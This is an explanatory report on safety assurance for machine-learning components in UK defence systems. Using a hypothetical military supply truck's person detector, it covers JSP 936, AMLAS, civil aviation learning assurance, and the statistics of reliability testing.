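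The Ministry of Defence wants the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Completeness means taking account of how often things occur in the real world, while balance can mean deliberately including rare cases more often than they occur, so that the network learns them. The mix of cases affects the measured miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 1% of standing people and 20% of crouching ones. If one person in a thousand crouches, it misses about 1.02% of people overall, but in a test set where half the people crouch, it misses 10.5%. Both figures are correct, so anyone who quotes one in a safety case has to state the mix behind it.

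Good data and a sound algorithm do not guarantee good behaviour. Delseny and colleagues describe three kinds of error that can still occur. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the right behaviour, the training images are only a sample of what the camera will see, and training may stop before it finds the best weights. To satisfy the ministry's rule, engineers therefore have to test the trained network as well as inspect the algorithm and the data. JSP 936 requires three separate sets of data: one for training, one for the developers to judge when training has gone far enough, and one for a separate team to verify the result. Engineers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to organise this kind of evidence into an argument.

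The ministry does not assume that such a demonstration will always be possible. It uses "assurance risk" to mean the risk that the assurance process itself falls short, for example because requirements are imprecise or traceability is lost. A project must not adopt AI if that risk is too high. JSP 936 does not define "too high", so the threshold is a matter of judgement.

### Whether JSP 936 is still current

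The published text of JSP 936 is version 1.1, from November 2024. The Ministry of Defence promised to review it at least every two years, so a review is now due, but there seems to be no newer version. In October 2025 the ministry called JSP 936 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. The ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record its ethics advisers discussing in December how to strengthen the policy. In 2026, *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, still treated JSP 936 as the ministry's AI directive.

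Putting the directive into practice has been slower. In the cover note, the ministry called it in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* reports that the Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook with templates for documenting models and systems. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, in June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive. One is deciding when evidence and argument are adequate, which matters here because there is no fixed test for "meeting the intent" of a requirement.

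### Four problems that people confuse

Critics of learned components often describe them as black boxes, as non-deterministic or as constantly changing. These problems are distinct from the lack of a specification, and a system can have any one of the four without the others.

| Problem | Meaning | A system with only this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | Nobody has written down the correct behaviour for every case | A readable brake program with no rule for a dead camera |
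| Opacity | Engineers cannot work out from the inside why the system gives an output | A fixed network trained to reproduce a published formula for braking distance |
| Randomness | The same input can produce different outputs | A route planner that picks at random from three approved routes |
| Continued learning | The system changes its behaviour in service | A controller that updates its estimate of brake wear by a known formula |

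The truck's detector has the first two problems. It does not have the fourth, because its engineers fix the weights before delivery. The third requires a distinction between training and use. *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, describes AI failures as non-deterministic, and Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic". This is a fair description of training, which usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same images can produce detectors that miss different people. But once the weights are fixed, the same image produces the same boxes, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. The detector is still unpredictable, because nobody knows which images it will get wrong.

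A remedy for one of these problems may not fix the others. Freezing the weights stops the detector from learning further but does not define what counts as a person. Repeating the training from the same starting weights makes the result reproducible, including its blind spots. A tool that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the detector's output reduces opacity and might reveal that the detector relies on helmets, but the engineers would still have to decide what it should rely on.

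### Scarce data, secrets and adversaries

Civilian developers of learned components face these problems too, but military conditions make the substitute for traceability harder to build. If data requirements are to replace low-level requirements, engineers need data that meet them, and the amount needed grows quickly as conditions are combined. Four lighting conditions, five postures, four kinds of clothing, five distances and three degrees of concealment make 1,200 combinations. At 100 images of each, the truck's team needs 120,000 images, including some of situations that rarely occur on the base.

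Combat data are scarcer still. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, under an agreement that will let it train military AI on battlefield data. Such data are valuable, but they come from particular sensors in a particular war, so the ministry's test of relevance still applies to each new use. JSP 936 gives matching sensor characteristics as one example of accuracy.

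Simulation can fill some gaps in real data. In the refuelling example, de Cacqueray and colleagues found that real images could not cover the operational design domain, so they planned to add images generated from 3D aircraft models. However, the Ministry of Defence cautions that AI can respond to different features of data than people do. A network trained on rendered soldiers that look convincing to an engineer might learn to recognise the unnaturally sharp outline that the rendering software draws around every figure. It would then perform well on more rendered images but badly on real soldiers.

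Secrecy limits who can check a trained model. A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and combining many records can raise it further. Reviewers without clearance may then be unable to examine the model or the images used to train it. Under Def Stan 00-056, contractors must tell the Ministry of Defence at the earliest opportunity about unavoidable restrictions on what a safety auditor can see. Early warning gives the ministry time to find another auditor, but it is not a substitute for independent review of the evidence.

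Adversaries are the most serious difficulty, because they can make test results a poor guide to future performance. Suppose the detector misses one person in 10,000 in a fair test. That rate will hold in use only if the images the detector receives resemble the test images. An intruder who discovers that a certain pattern of clothing defeats the detector can wear it every night, and the detector may then miss that intruder nearly every time. Checking that the installed software is the approved version would not detect the problem, because the intruder has not changed the software. An adversary could also create such a weakness by tampering with the training images, an attack called data poisoning.

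JSP 936 therefore requires security analysis of misleading inputs and poisoned data. When a project adapts a civilian robot or vehicle for military use, the team must identify how the new conditions differ from those its designers assumed, and test the AI in the new conditions. The ministry also wants projects to consider how a component should behave when an adversary pushes it outside its operational design domain, especially whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational". On the base, the truck can fail safe by stopping whenever the detector is unreliable. On a road under fire, stopping could kill the people waiting for its supplies or anyone travelling with it, and an enemy who learned how to trigger the stop could use it to attack them.

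## How a safety argument for a learned component is built

A team that cannot trace a detector's behaviour to written requirements still has to argue that the detector is safe enough. One method is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation with blanks for the details of a particular system. The team fills in the blanks, attaches its evidence, and returns to earlier stages if it finds a problem later.

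*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a hypothetical stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The same steps work for the supply truck's person detector, because both components learn from labelled images before they enter service. AMLAS mainly covers this kind of learning, and Paterson and colleagues did not design it for large language models.

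| Stage | Claim about the truck's detector | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | It meets the safety requirements allocated to it, on the base's roads and in the stated conditions | Hazard analysis, and descriptions of the truck, the roads and the detector |
| 2. Safety requirements | The measurable requirements capture the intent of the allocated ones | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The images are sufficient to develop and test it | Data requirements with reasons, a collection log, and checks on the images |
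| 4. Model learning | The network and training method are appropriate, and the network passes the developers' tests | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | It meets the requirements on images the developers never used | Independent test results and any mathematical proofs |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them on the truck's own computer, and the team will manage any departure from its assumptions | Integration tests, an assumptions log and a monitoring plan |

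### Scoping: what the truck needs from the detector

In the scoping stage, engineers decide how well the detector must perform for the truck to be safe. They state this requirement without mentioning neural networks, because it would apply to any component that did the job. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and consider how many signs the car will pass in that distance.

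For the truck, suppose that the accountable person will tolerate one missed person per million kilometres and that somebody is in the truck's path once every 100 km. The truck then encounters 10,000 people over that distance, so the detector may miss at most one in 10,000.

Engineers can measure how often people cross the road, but the tolerable failure rate is a judgement. If one missed person in ten died, this target would allow one death per 10 million km, the same rate that was classed as High over a truck's life under the US risk matrix. An official might well want a stricter target. Applying AMLAS would not reveal the problem, because Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input from the wider safety process. The scoping pattern includes an explicit assumption that this process identified the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole truck has to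 justify that assumption.

The requirement also depends on the truck's other safeguards. If a laser scanner caught nine in ten of the people the detector missed, the detector could miss one person in 1,000 without making the truck more dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues allow the team to relax the requirement in this way for safeguards that do not use machine learning. If the safeguard is a human supervisor, they want the team to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

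False detections matter too, because a vehicle that brakes for no reason can be hit from behind. Paterson and colleagues allowed the stop-sign detector a false detection in fewer than 1% of images. The truck's team could not use that figure because the truck's camera takes ten images a second and its controller brakes on a single detection. A 1% rate would stop the truck about every ten seconds. Limiting it to one needless stop in ten hours would require no more than one false detection in 360,000 images. The car can tolerate a higher rate because its decision software combines several images before acting.

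### Requirements that a test can check

The team then converts these requirements into measurements on images. AMLAS calls for at least performance and robustness requirements. Robustness requirements state how far conditions may vary before performance can drop.

This conversion can introduce a large error. Paterson and colleagues required the stop-sign detector to find a sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it. The truck's detector gets about eight images of each person and needs to find them in only one. With a 95% detection rate per image, it would miss about one person in 26 billion if its errors were independent. If whatever hid a person in the first image hid them in all eight, the detector would miss one person in 20. The real figure lies between these extremes, and the rate per image is not enough to calculate it. The team should therefore set the requirement per approach,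 meaning the whole sequence of images as the truck nears one person, and test it in the same way.

The truck's requirements might then be as follows.

| Subject | What the detector must achieve |
|---|---|
| Range and misses | Detect a person in the path between 10 and 6 metres away in at least 9,999 of every 10,000 approaches |
| False alarms | Cause no more than one needless stop in ten hours of driving |
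| Position | Place each person within 0.3 metres of their true position across the road |
| Lighting | Meet the three requirements above separately in direct sun, low sun ahead, overcast light and deep shadow |
| Posture and clothing | Meet the miss rate separately for each of five postures and four kinds of clothing |

The last two rows prevent a good average from hiding a detector's failure to find crouching soldiers. They also require the most imagination from experts, because a posture that nobody lists will have no requirement.

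Paterson and colleagues instead expressed performance as a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This common score accounts for missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes across many thresholds. Engineers score placement by dividing the overlap between the network's box and the human-drawn box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one is 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 3,000 of 5,000 pixels, so the placement score is 0.6.

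The score is useful for comparing networks, but the truck will run at one threshold, where two detectors with the same average score can miss different numbers of people. Paterson and colleagues accept that a single figure can rarely define safe performance, and they require the team to show that its chosen score satisfies each of the original requirements. The truck's team could avoid much of that work by measuring missed people and needless stops directly.

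Before going further, the team checks the requirements themselves. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a truck whose detector makes exactly as many errors as the requirements allow and see how often the truck hits someone. For the simulation, the team would also need to decide how closely to link errors in neighbouring images.

### The data claims

The images do part of the job of a specification, so the team sets requirements for them too. It then argues that those requirements are good enough and that the images meet them. AMLAS and JSP 936 name the same four properties, and the truck's team might make these claims:

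- **Relevance.** Every image comes from the truck's model of camera, mounted at the same height, and shows roads and uniforms like those on the base.
- **Completeness.** There are at least 100 images of each of the 1,200 combinations of lighting, posture, clothing, distance and concealment.
- **Accuracy.** Each box encloses the whole person, including any part behind an object, and a second person checks a random sample of boxes.
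- **Balance.** Crouching people appear as often as standing people.

Evidence for such claims is usually imperfect. In the stop-sign example, the developers wanted images of British road signs that were representative of the car's own camera, but their images were taken in Germany with a different camera. They removed the irrelevant signs and argued that the two cameras were comparable. They also merged rare wildlife warning signs into one class and added synthetic images of heavy rain because they had too few real ones.

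Each of these steps may be reasonable, but "comparable" is a judgement. If the truck's team made the same argument, a reviewer should want the detector tested with both cameras. The figure of 100 images per combination is also a judgement, and AMLAS gives no way to derive it. Paterson and colleagues themselves list as an open question how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective.

### Choosing and verifying a network

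During model learning, the developers keep a log of what they tried and why. It might record that they chose a type of network that had worked in similar vehicles and started from weights trained for another truck to save time. The log helps a reviewer find weak decisions, but it is only evidence that the developers had reasons, and those reasons may have been bad.

Training is partly random, so the developers usually have several networks that pass their internal tests. One might miss fewer people while another causes fewer needless stops. The developers can discard any network that another matches or beats on both measures. To choose between the rest, someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a person than to stop needlessly.

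Verifiers then test the chosen network on images the developers have never used. AMLAS requires this work to be independent of development, which takes more than splitting one collection of images at random. At ten images a second, consecutive images are nearly identical. If one is used for training and the next for testing, a network can do well by memorising the training images. The truck's verifiers should film their own approaches on other days, with other people.

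Paterson and colleagues also want the verifiers to include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. Because the mix of cases changes the measured miss rate, the truck's team would need either a separate test that matches daily traffic on the base or results for each condition that it can weight by how often the condition occurs.

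Mathematical proof can supplement testing. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that models fog as an image change of adjustable strength and checks how strong the fog can become before the network's answer may change. In their illustration, the detector fails its requirement once the fog exceeds 0.5 on the tool's scale. To use that result, a team must show that real fog in the operating area stays below that level. The proof covers only versions of the verification images with fog added. Proof methods of this kind also cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

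### From the test bench to the truck

The network that drives the truck may differ slightly from the one that passed verification, because engineers often store the weights less precisely to fit the network on a small onboard computer. This can change some of its outputs, so they repeat the verification tests on the real hardware. They also log the assumptions behind the safety argument, such as the camera model and the range of lighting, and plan how to detect when one stops being true, for example with run-time monitors.

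Experience in service can also show that the original hazard analysis was incomplete. Paterson and colleagues report such a case from a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, its team identified a hazard they had missed during design, in which the system correctly recognised cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The truck could have a similar failure. If a person lies partly in its path and the detector draws a box around only the part of them outside the path, the truck will still hit them even though the detector has found them.

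### What other templates add

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. These also cover hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, a safety monitor, and changes to the system over time. They use the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation.

Their most useful addition is the defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be wrong. Reviewers write defeaters beside the claims they apply to, and the team revises the argument to answer them. One defeater for the truck might be that everyone in the test images knew a camera was filming them, so nobody was running or looking at a phone. To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with officials from the ministry and Dstl and specialists from the US and Germany.

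Adelard's templates also make some reasoning steps explicit. An engineer might replace the vague claim "the detector is reliable" with "the detector meets the five requirements in the table". Bloomfield and colleagues require the engineer to justify the replacement with a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. If someone later shows that the list of postures omits people on bicycles, the side claim fails even though every test result is still correct.

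Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates for not linking the argument to machine learning development activities. The criticism is fair, but the templates work well alongside AMLAS. A development team can use AMLAS to plan what evidence to produce, and reviewers can use Adelard's defeaters to challenge it.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, took a third approach in SCSC-153B, a list of assurance objectives for autonomous systems. A team can use such a list to find subjects it has forgotten, but it still has to write the argument. Hawkins and colleagues direct readers to an earlier edition of the list for questions about safe autonomy that AMLAS does not cover.

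### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Civil aviation regulators start from the development process. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe it as ordinary development assurance adapted to data.

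Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W, in which engineers first specify, train and verify the model, then implement it on aircraft hardware and verify it again. The process has much in common with AMLAS, which its designers drew on. It adds requirements to explain outputs to engineers and pilots, and to record data for monitoring and accident investigations. The applicant must satisfy a list of objectives but does not have to write an overall safety argument.

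The joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, known as WG-114 and G-34, has been turning this process into a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August until mid-September 2025, but the committee does not seem to have published the standard yet. In late October 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's earlier target of the end of 2025 had already slipped to June 2026 in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025).

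The regulations are unfinished too. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present.

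The first edition of ED-324 will cover only components at assurance levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Aviation engineers give each component a level from A, for the most dangerous failures, to E, for failures with no safety effect. A failure that could kill someone normally leads to level A or B, so the standard would not cover a component as critical as the truck's detector.

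According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. Britain's prescriptive software standard of 1997 had a similar weakness. The FAA instead expects evidence about the deployed model, including its expected error, how much its output changes when its input changes slightly, and how it behaves outside its operational design domain.

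The FAA has agreed on acceptable evidence for one simple case. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved this as a way to show compliance. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA did not reduce the assurance requirements just because the network was a small part of a larger system.

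### What happened when engineers tried these methods

Much of the published experience comes from outside defence. Paterson and colleagues report that one group applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, which is similar to the truck's detector, and found the operating context and safety requirements especially important. Another group applied it to software that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. Scoping and requirements were a significant challenge because the condition is so uncertain, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what would make a treatment unsafe.

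De Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus applied a draft of ED-324 to two defence examples, their refuelling case and a drone that finds military targets in infrared images, and concluded that the process suited both. Because the examples were illustrative, the work is evidence that engineers can write military requirements in the form the draft expects, but only weak evidence that the resulting systems would be safe.

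The target recognition case shows how a military threat can become a data requirement. Because an enemy may use decoys, de Cacqueray and colleagues required decoys in 10% of the images in most data sets and in 40% of the images that test robustness. They assigned the component to level E, since a human operator makes the decisions. That rating is questionable, because an operator who trusts the display too much could approve an attack on a civilian lorry that the network had labelled a missile launcher. De Cacqueray and colleagues still recommended using the learning assurance process, mainly to make the system more effective.

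The main difficulty for De Cacqueray and colleagues was secrecy between customer and supplier. An armed force may not tell a company exactly where or how it will use a system. The company may then define the wrong operating conditions, collect images that match them, and test the network against the wrong requirements. The detector could then fail in the field even if every document was in order. They suggest involving the customer in training the model.

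Developers may also have to retrain the network and qualify it again when an enemy introduces a new decoy, perhaps far more often than in civil aviation. The draft standard, ED-324, does not cover models that learn in service. Even when finished, it would not automatically apply to European military aircraft, because each country regulates its own.

Thales has worked on naval cameras. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, April 2026) outlines a framework aligned with AMLAS that becomes stricter as human control decreases. Under the framework, engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) to find hazards that arise when a working system operates in unsuitable conditions. The truck needs SOTIF most, because a detector can miss a soldier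 in deep shadow without malfunctioning. Murali's outline does not include results, so it is unclear how well the framework works in practice.

Thales (2026) also argues that defence should pay less attention to the model and more to what surrounds it, including data, monitoring, cyber security and human oversight. Thales has a commercial interest in selling such systems, but Paterson and colleagues, who work at a university, similarly warn that developers too often assess a technology's safety without considering the system around it.

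### How much evidence is enough

The main objection to the AMLAS patterns is that they organise evidence without specifying how much a team needs. Two teams could fill in every pattern for the truck, one after testing 1,000 approaches and the other after testing a million. Both teams would claim that their test data are "sufficient", and nothing in the patterns would show that one argument was much stronger. Learning assurance has the same gap, since EASA's definition requires only "an adequate level of confidence".

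Hawkins and colleagues leave others to set the acceptable level of risk, which can come from the performance of an existing system, established standards, or the views of experts and users. The truck's team might, for example, compare the detector with the soldiers who now drive supply trucks on the base. This division of work is sensible, but it settles only how often the detector may miss people. The team still needs to know how strong the evidence for that rate must be.

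Aviation regulators scale the amount of work with the assurance level and have so far kept learned components out of the most critical roles. This approach is defensible for an altitude adviser but offers little help to a team whose detector could kill someone.

Regulators are also trying to quantify the evidence. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project led by Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, to find concrete ways of meeting its learning assurance objectives. One EASA objective requires applicants to calculate a limit on how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. Such limits are valid only if the new inputs come from the same kinds of conditions as the development data, and an adversary can prevent that. Even when the conditions do match, demonstrating a very low miss rate takes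 a great deal of testing.

With Adelard's templates, the team can stop when reviewers judge that no significant doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss calculating the remaining confidence, but call the mathematics for this "very much a research topic". For now, when the team stops usually depends on the reviewers, and tired or deferential reviewers will stop sooner than determined ones.

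The objection is correct, though it also applies to safety cases for conventional equipment. A completed template at least shows an official which judgements the argument depends on. For the truck, these include the tolerable miss rate, the 100 images per combination and any claim that two cameras are comparable. The official can then reject a particular number or ask for more tests.

There is little evidence on whether this leads to safer systems. Paterson and colleagues are using case studies to evaluate how feasible AMLAS is and how clear the resulting safety cases are. A clear safety case is easier to criticise, but these studies will not measure whether systems assured this way have fewer accidents.

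## How much safety testing can show

The truck's detector must not miss the person in its path on more than one approach in 10,000. The team can use statistics to calculate how many test approaches it needs to support a claim that the detector meets this limit, but the calculation is valid only if the tests satisfy conditions that are hard to meet with a learned component.

### The zero-failure bound

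Let p be the probability that the detector misses the person on any one approach. If the approaches are independent, the probability of n approaches without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor detector can easily pass a short test by luck, so the team chooses n large enough that a detector exactly at the permitted limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p. Engineers call the result a claim with 95% confidence. This means a detector worse than the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that this detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

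| Claimed miss rate | Approaches needed with no miss | Approaches needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

Staging 29,956 approaches would take a team about 125 days at one approach every two minutes, eight hours a day. Waiting for that many people to cross the truck's path in ordinary traffic would take 3 million km of driving. The detector has to meet the miss rate separately for each of five postures, so the full total is about 150,000 approaches. A team that stopped after 1,000 approaches without a miss could claim only a miss rate below about 3 in 1,000.

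If the detector misses one person, the team needs 47,437 approaches in total, with no second miss. The team must choose in advance between this plan and the one that requires 29,956 approaches with no misses. If it starts with the shorter plan and extends the test only after a miss, a detector exactly at the limit will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the team retrains the network or otherwise changes the detector after the miss, it must start counting again because it is testing a different detector.

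The zero-failure test also rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses one person in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 approaches without a miss. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets the size of a test by limiting both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. To give this detector an 80% chance of passing, the team would need to plan about 195,000 approaches and allow up to 12 misses.

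### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

For the most critical systems, testing would take impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

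Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experimental program, the trend suggested that programmers would reach the target failure rate after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The other shortcut was redundancy. If three versions of a program each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Showing that coincident failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable enough.

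The truck's laser scanner raises the same difficulty. If it catches nine in ten of the people the detector misses, the detector can be allowed to miss one person in 1,000, which takes only 2,995 approaches to show. But the team must also show that the scanner does catch nine in ten of the people the detector misses. By the same formula, that takes 29 misses, all caught by the scanner. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 will produce 29 misses in about 29,000 approaches, so relying on the scanner saves almost no testing. Staging difficult cases would produce misses faster, but those misses might differ from the ones that occur in service.

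Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University London, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they still thought that testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, could not support the claims that some applications require. But they rejected the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that readers often attributed to them. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its owners can afford.

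At 20 km/h, one missed person per million km is one every 50,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would call moderate reliability. Testing the truck to that level is expensive but possible.

### What prior evidence can add

Before testing, the team knows how it built the detector and how similar ones have performed. Bayesian inference combines beliefs based on this knowledge with test results. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence in the detector that the test results could give under any set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

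Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derived formulas of this kind for classifiers, meaning software that sorts its inputs into categories. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence a that the failure probability is no higher than a strict target t, and wants to claim that it is no higher than p. After n tests without a failure, the formula becomes:

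confidence = a(1 − t)ⁿ / [a(1 − t)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the assessor's degree of belief, unlike the 95% in the earlier test. The formula is pessimistic because it assigns all the assessor's doubt to values just above p, where a bad detector is hardest to distinguish from a good one.

An assessor may already be 90% confident, before testing, that the truck's detector misses at most one person in a million. The assessor then needs about 7,500 approaches without a miss, a quarter of the usual number, to be 95% confident in the one-in-10,000 claim. If the assessor starts out 50% confident, the number is about 29,700, so the prior belief barely reduces the testing needed.

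If the same 90% confident assessor is also certain that the detector is no better than one miss in ten million, a single miss raises the number of approaches needed to about 77,000, compared with 47,437 with no prior belief. This is because the conservative calculation treats a miss as very unlikely from an excellent detector, and therefore as strong evidence that the detector is a poor one.

Salako and Muhammad also found that less detailed records can make a classifier look better than it should. They considered an assessor who believes some errors are inevitable but has no evidence about how rare each type can be. If the log shows whether a single failure was a missed danger or a false alarm, the assessor's conservative confidence drops to zero and later successes cannot restore it. If the log for the same classifier shows only that something failed, the assessor's confidence can recover.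 The truck's team should record missed people and needless stops separately, and find evidence about how rare each can realistically be.

### Conditions that learned components break

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and represent real use, that the system does not change, and that someone judges each result correctly.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. The truck's team might recruit 100 soldiers and film each one 300 times. If the detector's success depends mainly on what a soldier looks like, the team has 100 independent tests, not 30,000. With no misses, it could claim only a miss rate below about 3%. The actual number of independent tests is probably somewhere between 100 and 30,000. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, similarly warns that duplicate inputs and clusters can make test results for image classifiers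 less informative than the same number of independent results.

Representative tests also differ from tests that are good at finding faults. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. The number of difficult cases the truck's detector gets wrong therefore does not show how often it will fail on the base, unless the team weights each case by how often it occurs there.

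Tests that represent ordinary use cannot show how often a detector will fail against an adversary. If one person in a million wears a clothing pattern that defeats the detector, 29,956 representative approaches have only a 3% chance of including it. The detector can pass, and the claim about ordinary traffic can be true, without any protection against an intruder who knows the pattern. More tests of the same kind would hardly help, which is why Zhao treats security as a separate argument. The team can report how hard skilled attackers searched for such a pattern, but an unsuccessful search does not give a failure probability.

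Test results overstate a network's performance if the test images resemble the training images or if the team reuses a test set. Suppose a team tests 20 networks that are all exactly at the permitted limit, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing. There is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The team must therefore choose its network before the final test, and it needs new test data if it retrains the network after seeing the results.

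Records from service avoid some of these problems, but they are harder to judge. When the truck brakes and nobody is hurt, that does not prove braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened without the intervention, but their calculations do not account for mistakes in that reconstruction. If the truck fails to detect a person who then jumps out of the way, there may be no record of the failure.

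### Dividing up the input space

A test set contains only a few of the images a camera could produce. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, tried to estimate what happens between them. Dstl, the defence science laboratory, funded the work, and two of its staff were co-authors. The method has four steps:

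1. Divide all possible inputs into cells so small that everything in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Use operational data to estimate how often inputs will fall in each cell.
3. Sample random points in each cell and measure how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency, then add up the results and their uncertainties.

Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The average error rate across cells was 0.30%. Weighting the cells by how often inputs fell in them raised the average to 0.49%, because the network made most of its mistakes where inputs were common.

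The network's error rate on held-out test data was 1.8%, nearly four times the weighted estimate. One possible reason is that Dong and colleagues gave each cell containing no data the label the network predicted most often there, so a consistent mistake counts as correct. They acknowledge that this fails where the network performs very badly. A detector that never recognises crouching soldiers could therefore get a good score if none appear in the data.

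The reported uncertainty is also doubtful. Dong and colleagues reported a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above their estimate. Their formula gives this bound only if the number they list as a variance is actually a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be about 0.9%.

Photographs have too many pixels for this kind of division, so Dong and colleagues used a second network to compress each one to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated frequencies from those, and tested only a sample of cells. This version ignores the uncertainty in each cell's frequency and error rate. They applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground robot that recognised five traffic signs. Training on deliberately altered images improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability. On the ground robot, the same training cut mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warned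 that such a trade-off could make a system less reliable.

The method also covers only whether a network labels an object correctly. Dong and colleagues left the object's position, the timing of detection, and tracking for later work, and the truck needs at least the first two.

Some later work uses larger groups that people can describe. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies systems of several language models, groups inputs by features that predict difficulty and allows for uncertainty about how often each group occurs. The truck's team could do the same with postures. If a detector misses 1% of standing people and 20% of crouching ones, and between one in 1,000 and one in 20 people are crouching, the overall miss rate is between about 1.02% and 1.95%. A cautious official would use the higher figure. The team would not have to label empty cells, but it would still have to think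 of every important group.

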